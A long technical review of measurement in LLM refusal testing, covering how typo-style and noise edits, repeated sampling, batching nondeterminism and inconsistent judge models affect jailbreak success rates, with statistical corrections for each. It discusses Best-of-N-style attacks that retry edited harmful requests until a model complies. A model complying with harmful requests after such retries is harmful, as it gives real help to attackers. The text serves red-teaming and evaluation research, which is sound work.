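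*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a measure with the same mathematics, counting an attack on a request as successful only if all $k$ attempts succeed. For $k=2$, the expected success rate is $\text{E}[p^2]$, and dividing it by the one-shot rate gives $r$. But $p$ varies from request to request in that paper, so the formula would give the share of variance from differences between requests rather than between wordings.

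### Measuring the spread directly

Biroli drew many responses to each edited version, which avoids inferring the spread from successful prompts. The largest runs used 400 AdvBench requests, with 100 edited versions of each request and 300 responses per version, all at temperature 1. Two smaller runs on other model families used 100 requests, with 40 versions of each and 32 responses per version.

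Most of these edits added random noise to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model, leaving the text unchanged. Biroli adjusted the amount of noise for each model to keep compliance low but measurable. A separate run on one model used character edits like those in the Best-of-N attack, at lower rates.

For each request, Biroli describes the compliance probabilities of the edited versions with a beta distribution. If its parameters are $a$ and $b$, the average compliance is $a/(a+b)$ and the wording share has a simple form:

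$$\text{wording share} = \frac{1}{a+b+1}$$

Biroli's paper doesn't report wording shares, but its fitted parameters are enough to calculate them for a typical request on each model. For Qwen2.5-3B, Biroli gives typical values of $a = 0.41$ and $b = 8$, which imply an average compliance of 4.9% and a wording share of 11%.

| Model | Average compliance | Wording share |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.6% | 35% |
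| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.7% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.9% | 2% |

Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 2 9B comply about equally often on average, so an attack that uses a new edit on every try would have about the same chance of success against either model on a typical request. But the compliance rate varies much more between edited versions on Qwen, which confirms with real models that the average doesn't determine the spread.

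The models' internal activations also suggest that each edit has a lasting effect. A simple linear model used the activation at the last token of the prompt, before any response, to predict which versions of a request would get more harmful responses. It explained about 70% of the variation between versions for both Qwen models and 76% for Llama, but only 19% for Gemma. Gemma's figure is low partly because its versions differed so little that much of the measured variation was sampling noise.

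With character edits, the wording share for a typical request on Qwen2.5-3B was about 8%, with an average compliance of 1.5%. That share is lower than any of the rough estimates for the commercial models in the Best-of-N experiments, but the models, the strength of the edits and the judge all differed.

The shares above depend heavily on the judge. They use labels from Granite Guardian, a small safety model, which labeled 4.4% of Qwen2.5-3B's responses in the largest run as unsafe. A stricter judge labeled only 0.3% of the same responses as unsafe, and with its labels the wording share for a typical request falls from 10% to below 1%. In a blind check by hand, only 14% of the responses that Granite Guardian had flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter judge. Much of the 10% may therefore come from edits that change how often Granite Guardian labels safe responses as unsafe.

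### Why the typo experiments found so little gain

Vega and colleagues also compared edited and unedited prompts with equal numbers of sampled responses, but in most cases their edits raised the success rate only a little or lowered it. Several differences between the two experiments could explain this.

Rare successes seldom show up in only 25 tries. Suppose edits raise a request's chance of compliance from 0.01% to 0.2% per try. The chance of at least one success would then rise from 5% to 63% over 500 tries, but only from 0.2% to 5% over 25.

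The success thresholds also differed. Hughes and colleagues required one harmful response for both edited and unedited prompts, while Vega and colleagues used tuned thresholds that required two or three for edited prompts but only one for unedited ones. If a model complies with a request 2% of the time, it has a 40% chance of complying at least once in 25 tries, but only a 1.3% chance of complying at least three times.

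When Vega and colleagues used a threshold of one for every prompt, the average effect of character edits on the success rate at temperature 1 rose from 4.4 to 14.7 points for Llama 2 7B and from -0.3 to 10.0 points for Llama 3 8B. Edits still lowered the success rate for Llama 3.1 8B, but by 6.3 points instead of 13.4. The common threshold is biased toward edited prompts, so the true effect for each model is probably between the two estimates.

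The two studies also started from very different baselines. In Vega and colleagues' study, unedited requests at temperature 1 had success rates between 26% and 98%, depending on the model. The implied baselines for the three commercial models in the Best-of-N table were between 2.5% and 19%, even with 20 times as many tries. When a model already complies with a request fairly often, retrying alone is enough and edits add little. Edits can also lower the success rate if they make the request harder to understand. For example, if compliance fell from 20% to 5% per try, the success rate within 25 tries would fall from 99.6% to 72%.

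These baselines depend on more than the choice of models. Both studies tested GPT-4o, although Vega and colleagues used only greedy decoding. It complied with 34.9% of their unedited requests in a single response. In the Best-of-N experiments, sampling 500 responses to each unedited request produced a harmful response for at most about 19% of the requests. The requests and the judge must explain much of this difference. Vega and colleagues used SORRY-Bench, which includes many borderline topics such as medical and legal advice, and their judge checked only whether the model complied. Hughes and colleagues used requests for clearly harmful help, ignored responses of 50 words or fewer, and reviewed flagged responses by hand.

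Their edits were also heavier than those of Vega and colleagues, who changed only 5% of the characters. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The two results are compatible, because whether $m$ is greater than $p_0$ depends on the request, the model and the edits.

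## Differences that remain at temperature zero

A model can give different responses to the same prompt even at temperature 0. In Larsen's study, between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts, depending on the model, changed verdict at least once in five greedy runs. Vega and colleagues used greedy decoding so that any change in the verdict would have to come from the edit, but this method doesn't fully rule out chance. A tester needs to know how large the variation between identical runs is before attributing a changed verdict to a typo.

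### How one prompt gets two greedy responses

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In one common 16-bit format, for example, numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 have to be even. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 has the same result. But adding the two 1s first and then 2,048 gives 2,050. Each token score in a language model depends on sums with thousands of terms. Hardware usually adds these at higher precision, but small rounding differences remain.

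A server usually processes several requests together in a batch. The batch size can affect how the software splits up each sum, and therefore the order of the additions. The same prompt can then get slightly different token scores depending on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, credits earlier work, including a 2025 blog post from the company Thinking Machines Lab, with establishing this mechanism.

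Most of these differences are too small to matter. But if the two leading tokens have scores of 10.000 and 9.999, a change of 0.002 in either score can reverse their order and make greedy decoding pick the other token. Under sampling at temperature 1, the same change would shift each token's probability by about 0.05 percentage points. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports a similar effect in judge models, whose votes can change at temperature 0 when they score two responses almost equally.

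Once one token differs between two runs, the rest of the response can differ completely, because each token depends on the text before it. This is more likely in long responses. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of differing, about 39% of 500-token responses will differ between two runs, but only about 1% will differ within the first ten tokens. The opening tokens largely determine whether a model refuses, so the text can change much more often than whether the model refuses. Reasoning models may be more affected because of their long chains of thought.

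### How often batching changes a refusal

Kadadekar ran each prompt with greedy decoding under two or more batch conditions and checked whether its label changed. The prompts included safety prompts, such as harmful requests, and ordinary capability questions as a control. If batching makes all output less stable, labels should change about equally often for both kinds of prompt.

The first of four studies scored 31,410 responses from three small models. Labels changed for 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of capability questions. In a smaller replication on a selected subset of prompts, the corresponding rates were 1.68% and 0.42%.

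Most of the apparent changes were scoring errors. The automated scorer sometimes gave different labels to two refusals that differed only in wording. A reviewer read 63 candidate changes and found that only 17 were real changes in behavior, which implies a rate of about 0.16% for the full set. That is close to the uncorrected 0.14% for capability questions. Kadadekar gives no corrected rate for those questions, so we can't tell how much of the original gap remains.

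The first study mostly sent requests at the same moment and left the server to batch them. As a check, Kadadekar submitted prompts as a single list to make sure the model processed them together. This "true batching" changed 0.80% of safety labels, and the results agreed with those of the original method 99.4% of the time. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because changes are so rare that the two methods would agree about 98.7% of the time even if they changed the labels of entirely different prompts. The check makes it less likely that the changes came from the way the requests reached the server, but it doesn't show that safety labels are especially fragile.

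In a second study, with 15 models and 127,224 records, the gap disappeared. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels, and the rate of safety changes ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. Models whose text changed more often under batching also had more changes in their safety labels, with a correlation of 0.91. Some of this correlation may come from scoring errors, because the study used pattern matching without a manual correction, and such errors have more chances to occur when a model often rewords its refusals.

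The third study, by Kadadekar, looked at continuous batching, in which new requests join a batch as others finish. It tested whether the other requests in a batch affect refusals and found no overall effect. But it could reliably detect only changes of at least 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected rate of 0.16%. In addition, Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that requests had shared a batch, which would tend to hide any effect.

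In the third study, 28 of the 31 changes were toward unsafe responses. That is a net change of 25 in 14,250 records, which is compatible with the null result for the overall rate. In the second study, 159 changes were toward refusal and 81 toward compliance, so neither direction appears to be more common in general.

The final study tested the cause directly. Kadadekar took 55 cases in which the label had apparently changed in the first study and reran them on the same hardware, once with standard software and once with batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With the standard software, 22 labels and 25 texts changed, while none changed with the batch-invariant kernels.

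This is strong evidence that the 22 changes depended on the order of the calculations, at least for this version of the software on this type of GPU. Kadadekar chose these cases because they had been unstable earlier, so the rate of 22 in 55 is a poor guide to how often ordinary prompts would change.

### Why the measured rates differ

Zhang and colleagues also used greedy decoding, on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and their reruns varied considerably more. When they repeated a test, only 12% to 58% of responses were identical, and 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed. They attribute the differences to changes in batch composition.

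The changes mostly canceled out, as random changes tend to. In nine conditions with 100 harmful requests each, rerunning the requests changed the refusal rate by at most two percentage points.

Larsen's rates of 4.9% to 12.0% look much higher, but they count a prompt if any of its five runs differs. If one label in five differs, the whole prompt counts as a flip, although only four of the ten possible pairs of runs disagree. We can estimate the share of pairs that disagree from the flip rate $F$ and the mean stability index at temperature 0:

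$$\text{pairwise disagreement} \approx (1-\text{SSI}) + 0.2F$$

The formula is exact if no prompt gets all three labels.

| Model | Any of five runs differs | Two runs differ (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 4.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 5.7% |

These estimates mostly overlap with the 1.0% to 4.3% that Zhang and colleagues found. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from differences in the number of runs.

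Judge noise explains some of the rest. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical greedy responses to each of 154 prompts, and Larsen's judge still gave mixed labels for nine of those prompts. So at least nine of that model's 81 flips came from the judge. Across all temperatures, the judge gave different labels to 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen 2.5 responses, compared with 0.44% for Llama. If these rates apply to all the greedy responses, judge noise alone could explain most of the 4.6% for Qwen 2.5 but less than a fifth of the 2.5% for Llama.

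The rates from Zhang and colleagues may also include noise from the judge, gpt-5-mini, which they report running at temperature 0. But *GPT-5 models*, a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message limiting the temperature to the default of 1, and the post's sample code uses gpt-5-mini. The judge may therefore have been sampling its verdicts.

The choice of prompts matters too, because tiny numerical differences can change a verdict only if the model is close to a tie at some step. Larsen's unstable copyright requests may therefore account for many of the greedy flips, but Larsen doesn't report those flips by category. The "partial" label also gives responses more ways to flip than Zhang and colleagues' two labels do.

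Kadadekar's corrected rate of 0.16% is far below the others, partly because a person checked the changed verdicts and removed the scoring errors. Neither of the other studies included this check. The studies also used different models and prompts, so testers can't use the 0.16% figure to correct results from other experiments.

### Comparing an edit with an identical rerun

The practical solution is to measure a rerun floor, the share of verdicts that change when the tester resends the same prompts under the same setting. If adding a typo changes 2% of verdicts and identical reruns also change 2%, the result gives no evidence that the typo had any effect.

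Let $p$ be the refusal probability of the original prompt over repeated greedy runs, and $p'$ that of the edited prompt. The chance that one run of each gives different verdicts is

$$p(1-p')+p'(1-p) = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p)+2p'(1-p')\big]}_{\text{average rerun floor}} + \underbrace{(p-p')^2}_{\text{effect of the edit}}$$

The first part is the disagreement we would expect between reruns of each version. Subtracting it leaves the squared change in refusal probability, averaged over the prompts. The tester should measure the floor for the edited prompts too, because an edit can move a request closer to a tie and make its verdict less stable.

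With 500 prompts, a 2% change and a 2% floor each mean ten changed verdicts. The difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a real effect on several prompts could easily go unnoticed. If the typo changed 25 verdicts, the excess of 15 would be about two and a half standard deviations, which is reasonable evidence of an effect.

The direction of the changes can provide evidence even when the totals match, as in Maddula's data. If changes were equally likely in either direction, ten changes after a typo would all go toward compliance only about once in 1,000 tests.

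In the greedy typo experiment by David and colleagues, 3% of verdicts changed after light typos, no more than in some of the identical reruns described above. About 15% changed after heavy typos, well above all the pairwise rates from those reruns. Rerun noise is therefore a plausible explanation only for the light-typo changes, though a floor from the same experiment would be a better comparison because the models and judges differed.

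The noise floor should be measured with the same number of runs as the edited test. If the greedy runs by Vega and colleagues weren't fully deterministic, numerical noise could have changed the verdict in any of the 25 runs on edited versions of a request, as could the edits themselves. The matching control would be 25 greedy runs of the original request.

Shuffling the prompts before the rerun also helps. Sending them in the same order on an otherwise idle machine may recreate the same batches, and the floor will then underestimate the variation on a busy server.

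### When the provider fixes the temperature

Many recent commercial models no longer let testers choose greedy decoding. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, doesn't support custom temperature or top-p values. It doesn't return token probabilities either, so testers can't use them to look for near ties.

In its guide *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove settings such as temperature unless they have turned the model's reasoning off. Developers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which suggests that testers can still set a temperature of 0 on those two. However, a model may refuse different requests when its reasoning is off.

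Several of Anthropic's models have similar restrictions. Tamba (2026) reports in *Necessary but Not Sufficient* that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 dropped the temperature setting. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page, Claude Fable 5's temperature must be 1.0 or left unset on Amazon's cloud service. The page also lists top-k sampling as unsupported, so testers can't force greedy decoding by limiting the choice to one token. LiteLLM, which provides software for connecting to different models, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature other than the default.

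Some services instead accept the temperature setting and ignore it, without an error to alert the tester. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes this behavior for requests that go through OpenRouter, which offers models from many companies. In a blog post, the software developer Schmalbach reports the same for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, citing Google's migration guide. The vendor EvoLink quotes Google as planning to return an error in future model generations. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0.

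If a service ignores the temperature setting, a tester who requests temperature 0 can unknowingly report ordinary sampling as greedy decoding. A typo test would then count variation from sampling as an effect of wording. Testers can check for this by sending one open-ended prompt several times. Numerical noise seldom changes the first few words, so responses that often begin differently suggest that the model is sampling.

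Testers can measure the effect of wording by repeating calls at the default temperature. Suppose a model refuses one wording in 19 of 20 calls and another in 11 of 20. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a standard error of about 12, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Unlike greedy decoding, this method also estimates how much the refusal probability changed at the temperature users get.

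Repeated calls are comparable only if the model stays the same. OpenAI updated the model behind its "chat-latest" name in June, August and October 2026. In September, it also fixed an image-processing bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna without changing their names, and advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations. If a tester sends all the original requests before an update and all the edited ones after it, the tester can mistake the update's effect for an effect of wording. Alternating between original and edited requests avoids this.

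Kadadekar recommends testing refusals on the same software and batch setting that users get. Customers of a hosted service usually can't see or control these, but they can report the service, the full model name, the reasoning and speed settings, and the dates of the calls. The service matters even for the same open model because hosts may store its weights at different precisions. In companion studies, Kadadekar found that lowering this precision had much larger effects than batching.

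## Variation added by the judge

The judge can change a verdict even when the model and the service stay the same. If a judge labels the same response "refuse" once and "comply" the next time, the model looks more random than it is. A judge may also consistently mislabel refusals with unusual phrasing. In that case, a temperature change or prompt edit that affects only how the model phrases its refusals will seem to change how often it refuses.

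### Refusals in unfamiliar words

Howard and colleagues measured how temperature changes the form of refusals. They took 1,019 harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten responses to each at three temperatures. A majority vote of three judge models determined whether each response was a refusal, and fixed rules then sorted the refusals by form.

| Response | Temp. 1.0 | Temp. 1.5 | Temp. 2.0 |
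|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a stock opening | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| Refusal with another typical phrase near the start | 16.6% | 23.0% | 26.7% |
| Refusal that only the judge models recognized | 6.5% | 9.2% | 18.5% |
| Coherent response that didn't refuse | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Incoherent or unclassified | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

Many older studies use a keyword judge, which counts a response as compliance unless it contains a phrase from a list. If the list held only the stock openings, the compliance rate would seem to rise by 25 percentage points, from 27.5% at temperature 1.0 to 52.7% at 2.0. The panel of judge models found an increase of only 2 points. Adding the other typical phrases would make the apparent increase smaller, but the rate would still seem to rise from about 11% to 26%.

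The panel makes mistakes too. Three of the researchers labeled 50 responses from several models by hand, and their majority label matched the panel's on 45. In all five disagreements, the panel labeled the response a refusal and most of the researchers didn't. Such errors are probably most common among the responses that only the panel labeled refusals, so the true rise in non-refusals may be larger than 2 points. But even if half of those responses were actually non-refusals, the rise would be about 8 points, a third of the rise the keyword judge would show.

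A keyword judge also exaggerates randomness at a fixed temperature. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 92% of the time and uses a stock opening in half of its refusals. The true decoding variance is $0.92 \times 0.08 = 0.074$. A keyword judge that recognizes only the stock opening records a refusal 46% of the time, which gives a variance of $0.46 \times 0.54 = 0.248$, more than three times the true value.

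The judge's errors also distort comparisons between models. With greedy decoding, a detector that matches known refusal openings missed 20% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals and 2.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Across the seven models tested, most of the refusals it missed changed the subject, objected to the request or declined in wording not on its list.

### Text that makes no sense

High temperatures can also produce degenerate text that neither refuses nor complies, and judge models label such text unreliably. Howard and colleagues therefore gave it a separate category. With Llama 3.1 8B at its default top-p setting, their detector flagged 70.5% of responses as degenerate at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at 2.0, so they switched to another sampling method for that model.

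Under other rubrics, the judge has to give gibberish one of the usual labels. Broadwater's broadest definition of failure includes gibberish. A rubric that calls a response harmful only if it gives specific, usable help would count gibberish as safe. Suppose that 70% of a model's responses are gibberish and the rest are refusals. Its failure rate is 70% under the first rubric and 0% under the second, and neither figure shows that the model refused every time it wrote something coherent.

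### Judges that sample their verdicts

A judge model generates its verdict token by token, so the verdict can vary for the same reasons as a refusal. Tamba found this variation in aisev, open-source safety-testing software from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software called its judge without setting a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, the verdicts on some items near the boundary between pass and fail disagreed up to about 50% of the time.

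Setting the temperature to 0 made the judge's verdicts more consistent but didn't remove all the variation. Tamba made 690 calls across two providers and five sampling configurations. Even when the judge could choose only the most likely token, one or two of seven borderline items got different verdicts on different runs. These figures describe hard cases, so they don't show how often a judge's verdict on a typical response changes between runs.

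*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judge models on 29 questions. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still gave inconsistent verdicts on seven of the questions.

Many newer judge models don't allow a temperature of 0. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of automated grading, several models each graded the work of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1, running at temperature 0, gave 65.2% of students the same total every time. GPT-5, which required a temperature of at least 1, did so for 13.0%. The models differ in other ways, so temperature may not explain the whole gap.

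Random judge errors affect average scores less than individual scores. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of a response's scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1.0, but the correlation between the average scores and the intended order of the responses stayed at about 0.88 at every temperature.

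Flip rates don't benefit from this averaging. Suppose a model refuses a prompt every time, but the judge reverses each label with a 5% probability. Over five runs, the prompt has a 23% chance of getting mixed labels. In this example, judge error alone produces a flip rate close to the one Larsen reported for Llama at temperature 1.0.

These errors can look like the effect of sampling or of wording, depending on the experiment. If a tester sends four wordings to the same model and judges one response to each, the labels will differ 19% of the time, and the tester may attribute the differences to the wording. If the tester judges many responses per wording, the errors instead add to the apparent decoding variance. In the earlier example with four wordings, a 5% error rate lowers wording's share of the variance from 22% to 16%. The total variance rises slightly, and the differences between wordings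 shrink because the errors pull every refusal rate towards 50%.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

Judge models are also sensitive to the wording of their own prompts. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the responses fixed and changed only the judge's instructions. Six models responded once to each of 400 HarmBench requests at temperature 0, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the responses with 12 prompts.

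All 12 prompts used the same definition of harm. Six asked the judge to assess a response claim by claim, and the other six asked for a single overall assessment. Three prompts in each group told the judge that it was an expert. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations.

The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. GPT-4.1's share varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Most of the variation came from rewording. Even among prompts with the same structure and framing, DeepSeek V3's share varied by up to 20.1 points.

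Zhang didn't repeat any judge prompt to measure noise, but noise can't account for a change of 24 points. Even if all 400 verdicts were coin flips, the harmful rate would have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the highest and lowest of 12 passes would typically be about 8 points apart. GPT-4.1's change of 2.1 points could be noise.

The effect was concentrated in one category:

| Category | Requests | Average harmful rate | Largest change |
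|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5% | 39.6 points |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3% | 5.4 points |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 5.5% | 4.3 points |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 15.0% | 3.5 points |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.4% | 3.1 points |
| General harm | 22 | 0.8% | 1.6 points |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% | 0.0 points |

Under every prompt, the judge called none of the harassment responses harmful, so the test included no borderline cases and doesn't show that judges are reliable on harassment. Cybercrime is better evidence of agreement, because the judge called those responses harmful almost as often as the copyright ones, yet the rate hardly changed.

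Copyright requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, so a change of 39.6 points in that category moves the overall rate by about 10 points. The other categories together could add less than 3 points.

These results suggest that the judge, as well as uncertainty in the models, may explain Larsen's unstable copyright prompts. If a judge's standard for copyright is unclear, small differences between two similar responses could change the label. Rejudging the same copyright responses would show how much of the instability comes from the judge.

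Zhang also reports that changing the judge's prompt can change which of two models looks safer. With one prompt, GLM-5 had a harmful rate of 7.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 5.8%. With another, the rates were 15.0% and 16.8%. To test how stable such orderings were, Zhang repeatedly drew random sets of requests from the original 400. The order of these two models depended on the judge's prompt in 83.6% of those sets.

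In the results for all 400 requests, only two pairs of models ever changed places: GLM-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Kimi K2.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Four pairs had reversals in more than half of the redrawn sets of requests, but that figure overstates the judge's influence. The reversals that appear only after redrawing also reflect the small number of harmful responses from some models. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate with every prompt, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for the lowest.

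Using one judge prompt throughout an experiment adds no variation of this kind between runs. The choice of judge prompt still determines which responses count as refusals, and so how large the sampling and wording effects appear. Results from studies that use different judge prompts are also hard to compare, as the very different wording shares from Biroli's two judges showed.

### Judging the same response again

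Testers can measure the judge's random errors by storing each response and judging it more than once. For one prompt, let $j_r$ be the chance that the judge labels response $r$ a refusal. The variance of a single verdict then has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\text{verdict}) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_r(j_r)}_{\text{responses}} + \underbrace{\text{E}_r\big[\,j_r(1-j_r)\,\big]}_{\text{judge}}$$

The chance that two verdicts differ is twice the variance. If $D_{\text{resp}}$ is how often two responses to the same prompt get different labels, and $D_{\text{judge}}$ is how often two judgments of the same response differ, then

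$$\text{Var}_r(j_r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(D_{\text{resp}} - D_{\text{judge}})$$

Suppose two responses to the same prompt get different labels 10% of the time, and rejudging a single response changes its label 4% of the time. The responses then contribute a variance of 0.03 and the judge 0.02, so 40% of the apparent randomness comes from the judge.

A tester can rejudge a random sample instead of every response. If 4% of the labels change in a sample of 500, the standard error of that figure is about 0.9 percentage points. The judge should use the same settings as in the main experiment, because its noise may differ at another temperature.

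Larsen's data contain a partial version of this control, because greedy decoding often produced the same text five times. The judge alone caused at least 9 of the 81 flips for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0, since the five responses in those cases were identical. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels to just one of the 643 prompts with five identical responses. Larsen left the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably added to the noise.

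We can use the judge's disagreement on identical responses to make a rough correction at temperature 1.0. The first column below estimates how often two responses to the same prompt get different labels, using the formula from the previous section.

| Model | Two responses differ | Same text, judged twice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.1% | 0.4% | 11.7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.4% | 3.6% | 7.8 points |

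The two models look about equally unstable before the correction, but Llama looks considerably less stable than Qwen after it. The correction assumes that the judge is as consistent on other responses as it is on identical ones. This may be false, because models probably repeat short stock refusals more often than long borderline answers.

### Errors that repetition can't reveal

A judge can also make the same mistake every time, which rejudging won't reveal. Larsen checked for this by having Llama 3.1 70B also judge the responses from two of the four models. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of about 35,000 responses. Since both labeled most responses as refusals, they would have agreed on about 71% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

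Even that figure understates the judges' disagreement on difficult responses. They agreed on only 46% of the 7,072 cases where at least one of them chose a label other than "refuse". Llama labeled 940 responses as refusals that Claude labeled as full compliance, while the reverse happened only six times.

Greedy decoding in the judge doesn't guarantee a lower flip rate either. The pooled flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 32% with Llama as the judge at temperature 0, and 27.3% with Claude as the judge at temperature 1.0. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the average flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Discarding disagreements also removes responses that really are borderline, so that drop isn't an estimate of judge noise.

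Two studies apply the subtraction to changes in the judge's own prompt. In one, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after rewrites that kept the safety policy's meaning, but it changed 6.8% when given the identical prompt again at temperature 0. After correcting for this, 1.1% remained, which is compatible with no effect. Other judges were almost perfectly consistent on identical prompts, so nearly all of their changes came from the rewrites.

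*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) includes a warning about this method. In the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the coherence of summaries. Through a direct connection, it agreed with itself 99.8% of the time on an identical prompt and 79.2% of the time on a reworded one, a loss of 20.6 points. With the same judge and prompts run through software for AI agents, the figures fell to 68.4% and 56.0%, a loss of only 12.4 points, so rewording seemed to matter less.

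Subtraction removes the disagreement that noise adds but doesn't correct for how much noise shrinks real differences. If a judge reverses each label with 10% probability, a 40-point difference in refusal probability shrinks to 32 points. The squared difference, which remains after subtraction, falls to 64% of its true value. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results from judges that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time. The same caution applies to experiments that compare original and edited requests.

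Judges can also decline to give a verdict. In the same study, a Claude Sonnet judge refused about a quarter of the items in a task on medical documents. In Zhang's experiment, 4.6% of the judge's outputs were unusable. If a tester's software counts missing verdicts as "safe", an edit that makes the judge decline more often will appear to make the model refuse more often. Reporting missing verdicts separately avoids this.

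Consistent judge errors are a particular risk in tests of wording, since editing the request can change the style of the response. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared judges' verdicts with 6,642 human-verified labels. Differences between models, attacks and types of request often reduced the judges' accuracy to near chance. Many attacks had inflated success rates because judges marked harmless responses as harmful.

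To catch errors like these, people need to read some of the responses without knowing which wording or temperature produced them. The sample should include both changed and unchanged verdicts, because people who read only the changed ones would miss real changes in behavior that the judge failed to detect. The judge model should be given the original request with every response, even when the model under test received an edited version. Otherwise a typo in the request could change the verdict even if it had no effect on the response.

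## Estimating the two shares from repeated samples of each wording

A tester who collects several responses to each wording can estimate how much of the variability comes from the wording and how much from sampling. It makes sense to check first whether the wording has any effect, and the result of that check depends heavily on what the tester compares the edited prompt with.

### Resamples and paraphrases as baselines

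*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) uses medical exam questions to show the problem. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 questions led DeepSeek-R1 to change its answer to 14.9% of them, and paraphrasing one sentence of each question instead led it to change 14.1%. Without the second figure, the first could be mistaken for evidence of gender bias.

Their main experiment revisits an earlier study of 100 patient descriptions. A model answers three yes-or-no questions about each patient: whether the patient can manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needs resources such as lab tests. The experiment tests four edits to the descriptions: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding hedges such as "maybe", and adding expressive language such as exclamations. The four edits, three questions and two Llama 3.1 models give 24 combinations.

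Yang and colleagues tested whether editing a prompt changed the answers more than resampling did. They drew ten answers to each original prompt and ten to each edited one, at a temperature of 0.7, then measured how much the two sets differed and averaged this over the 100 patients. To see how large a difference chance alone would produce, they pooled each patient's 20 answers, split them at random into two groups of ten, and measured the difference again, repeating this 10,000 times. If an edit has no effect, the difference between the original and edited sets should be typical of the random splits. In 14 of the 24 combinations, it was too large to be chance.

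The same test works for refusals, though rarely on a single request. Suppose a model refuses the original prompt ten times out of ten and the edited one six times out of ten. If we shuffle the 20 verdicts, all four non-refusals land in the same group 8.7% of the time, so even this gap could be chance. The test gains power from averaging over many requests, but requests that get the same verdict all 20 times add nothing. In the medical data, between 7 and 80 of the 100 patients had any disagreement among their 20 answers. Tests of harmful requests would often be near the low end of that range, because models refuse most of them every time.

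The researchers also had GPT-5.2 paraphrase each original prompt, changing about the same share of tokens as the edit did, and tested whether the edit changed the model's answers more than the paraphrase did. Only two combinations showed a significantly larger change on any of five measures. Both were among the 14 with significant effects against resampling, so the other 12 effects were not significant against paraphrase.

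Those 12 effects are unlikely to be sampling noise, because they had already passed the test against resampling, which shows whether a model responds differently to two texts at all. Comparison with paraphrases shows whether a particular edit matters more than an ordinary rewording of the same length. Yang and colleagues need that comparison because they want to know whether models react to gender or tone specifically, but resampling is the right baseline for separating wording from sampling. The 12 results suggest that neutral paraphrases also change the answers by more than chance, although the researchers didn't test the paraphrases against resampling.

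A typo usually doesn't change a prompt's meaning, so a tester could compare prompts containing typos with either resamples or paraphrases of the original prompt. The first comparison shows whether typos affect refusals, and the second shows whether they affect refusals more than other harmless rewordings do.

The paraphrases need to match the edit in length because heavier rewording changes more answers. Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers about managing at home when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they changed 60%. GPT-5.2 often couldn't match the heaviest edits and produced lighter paraphrases. These made the baseline easier to beat, so they can't explain why so few edits beat it.

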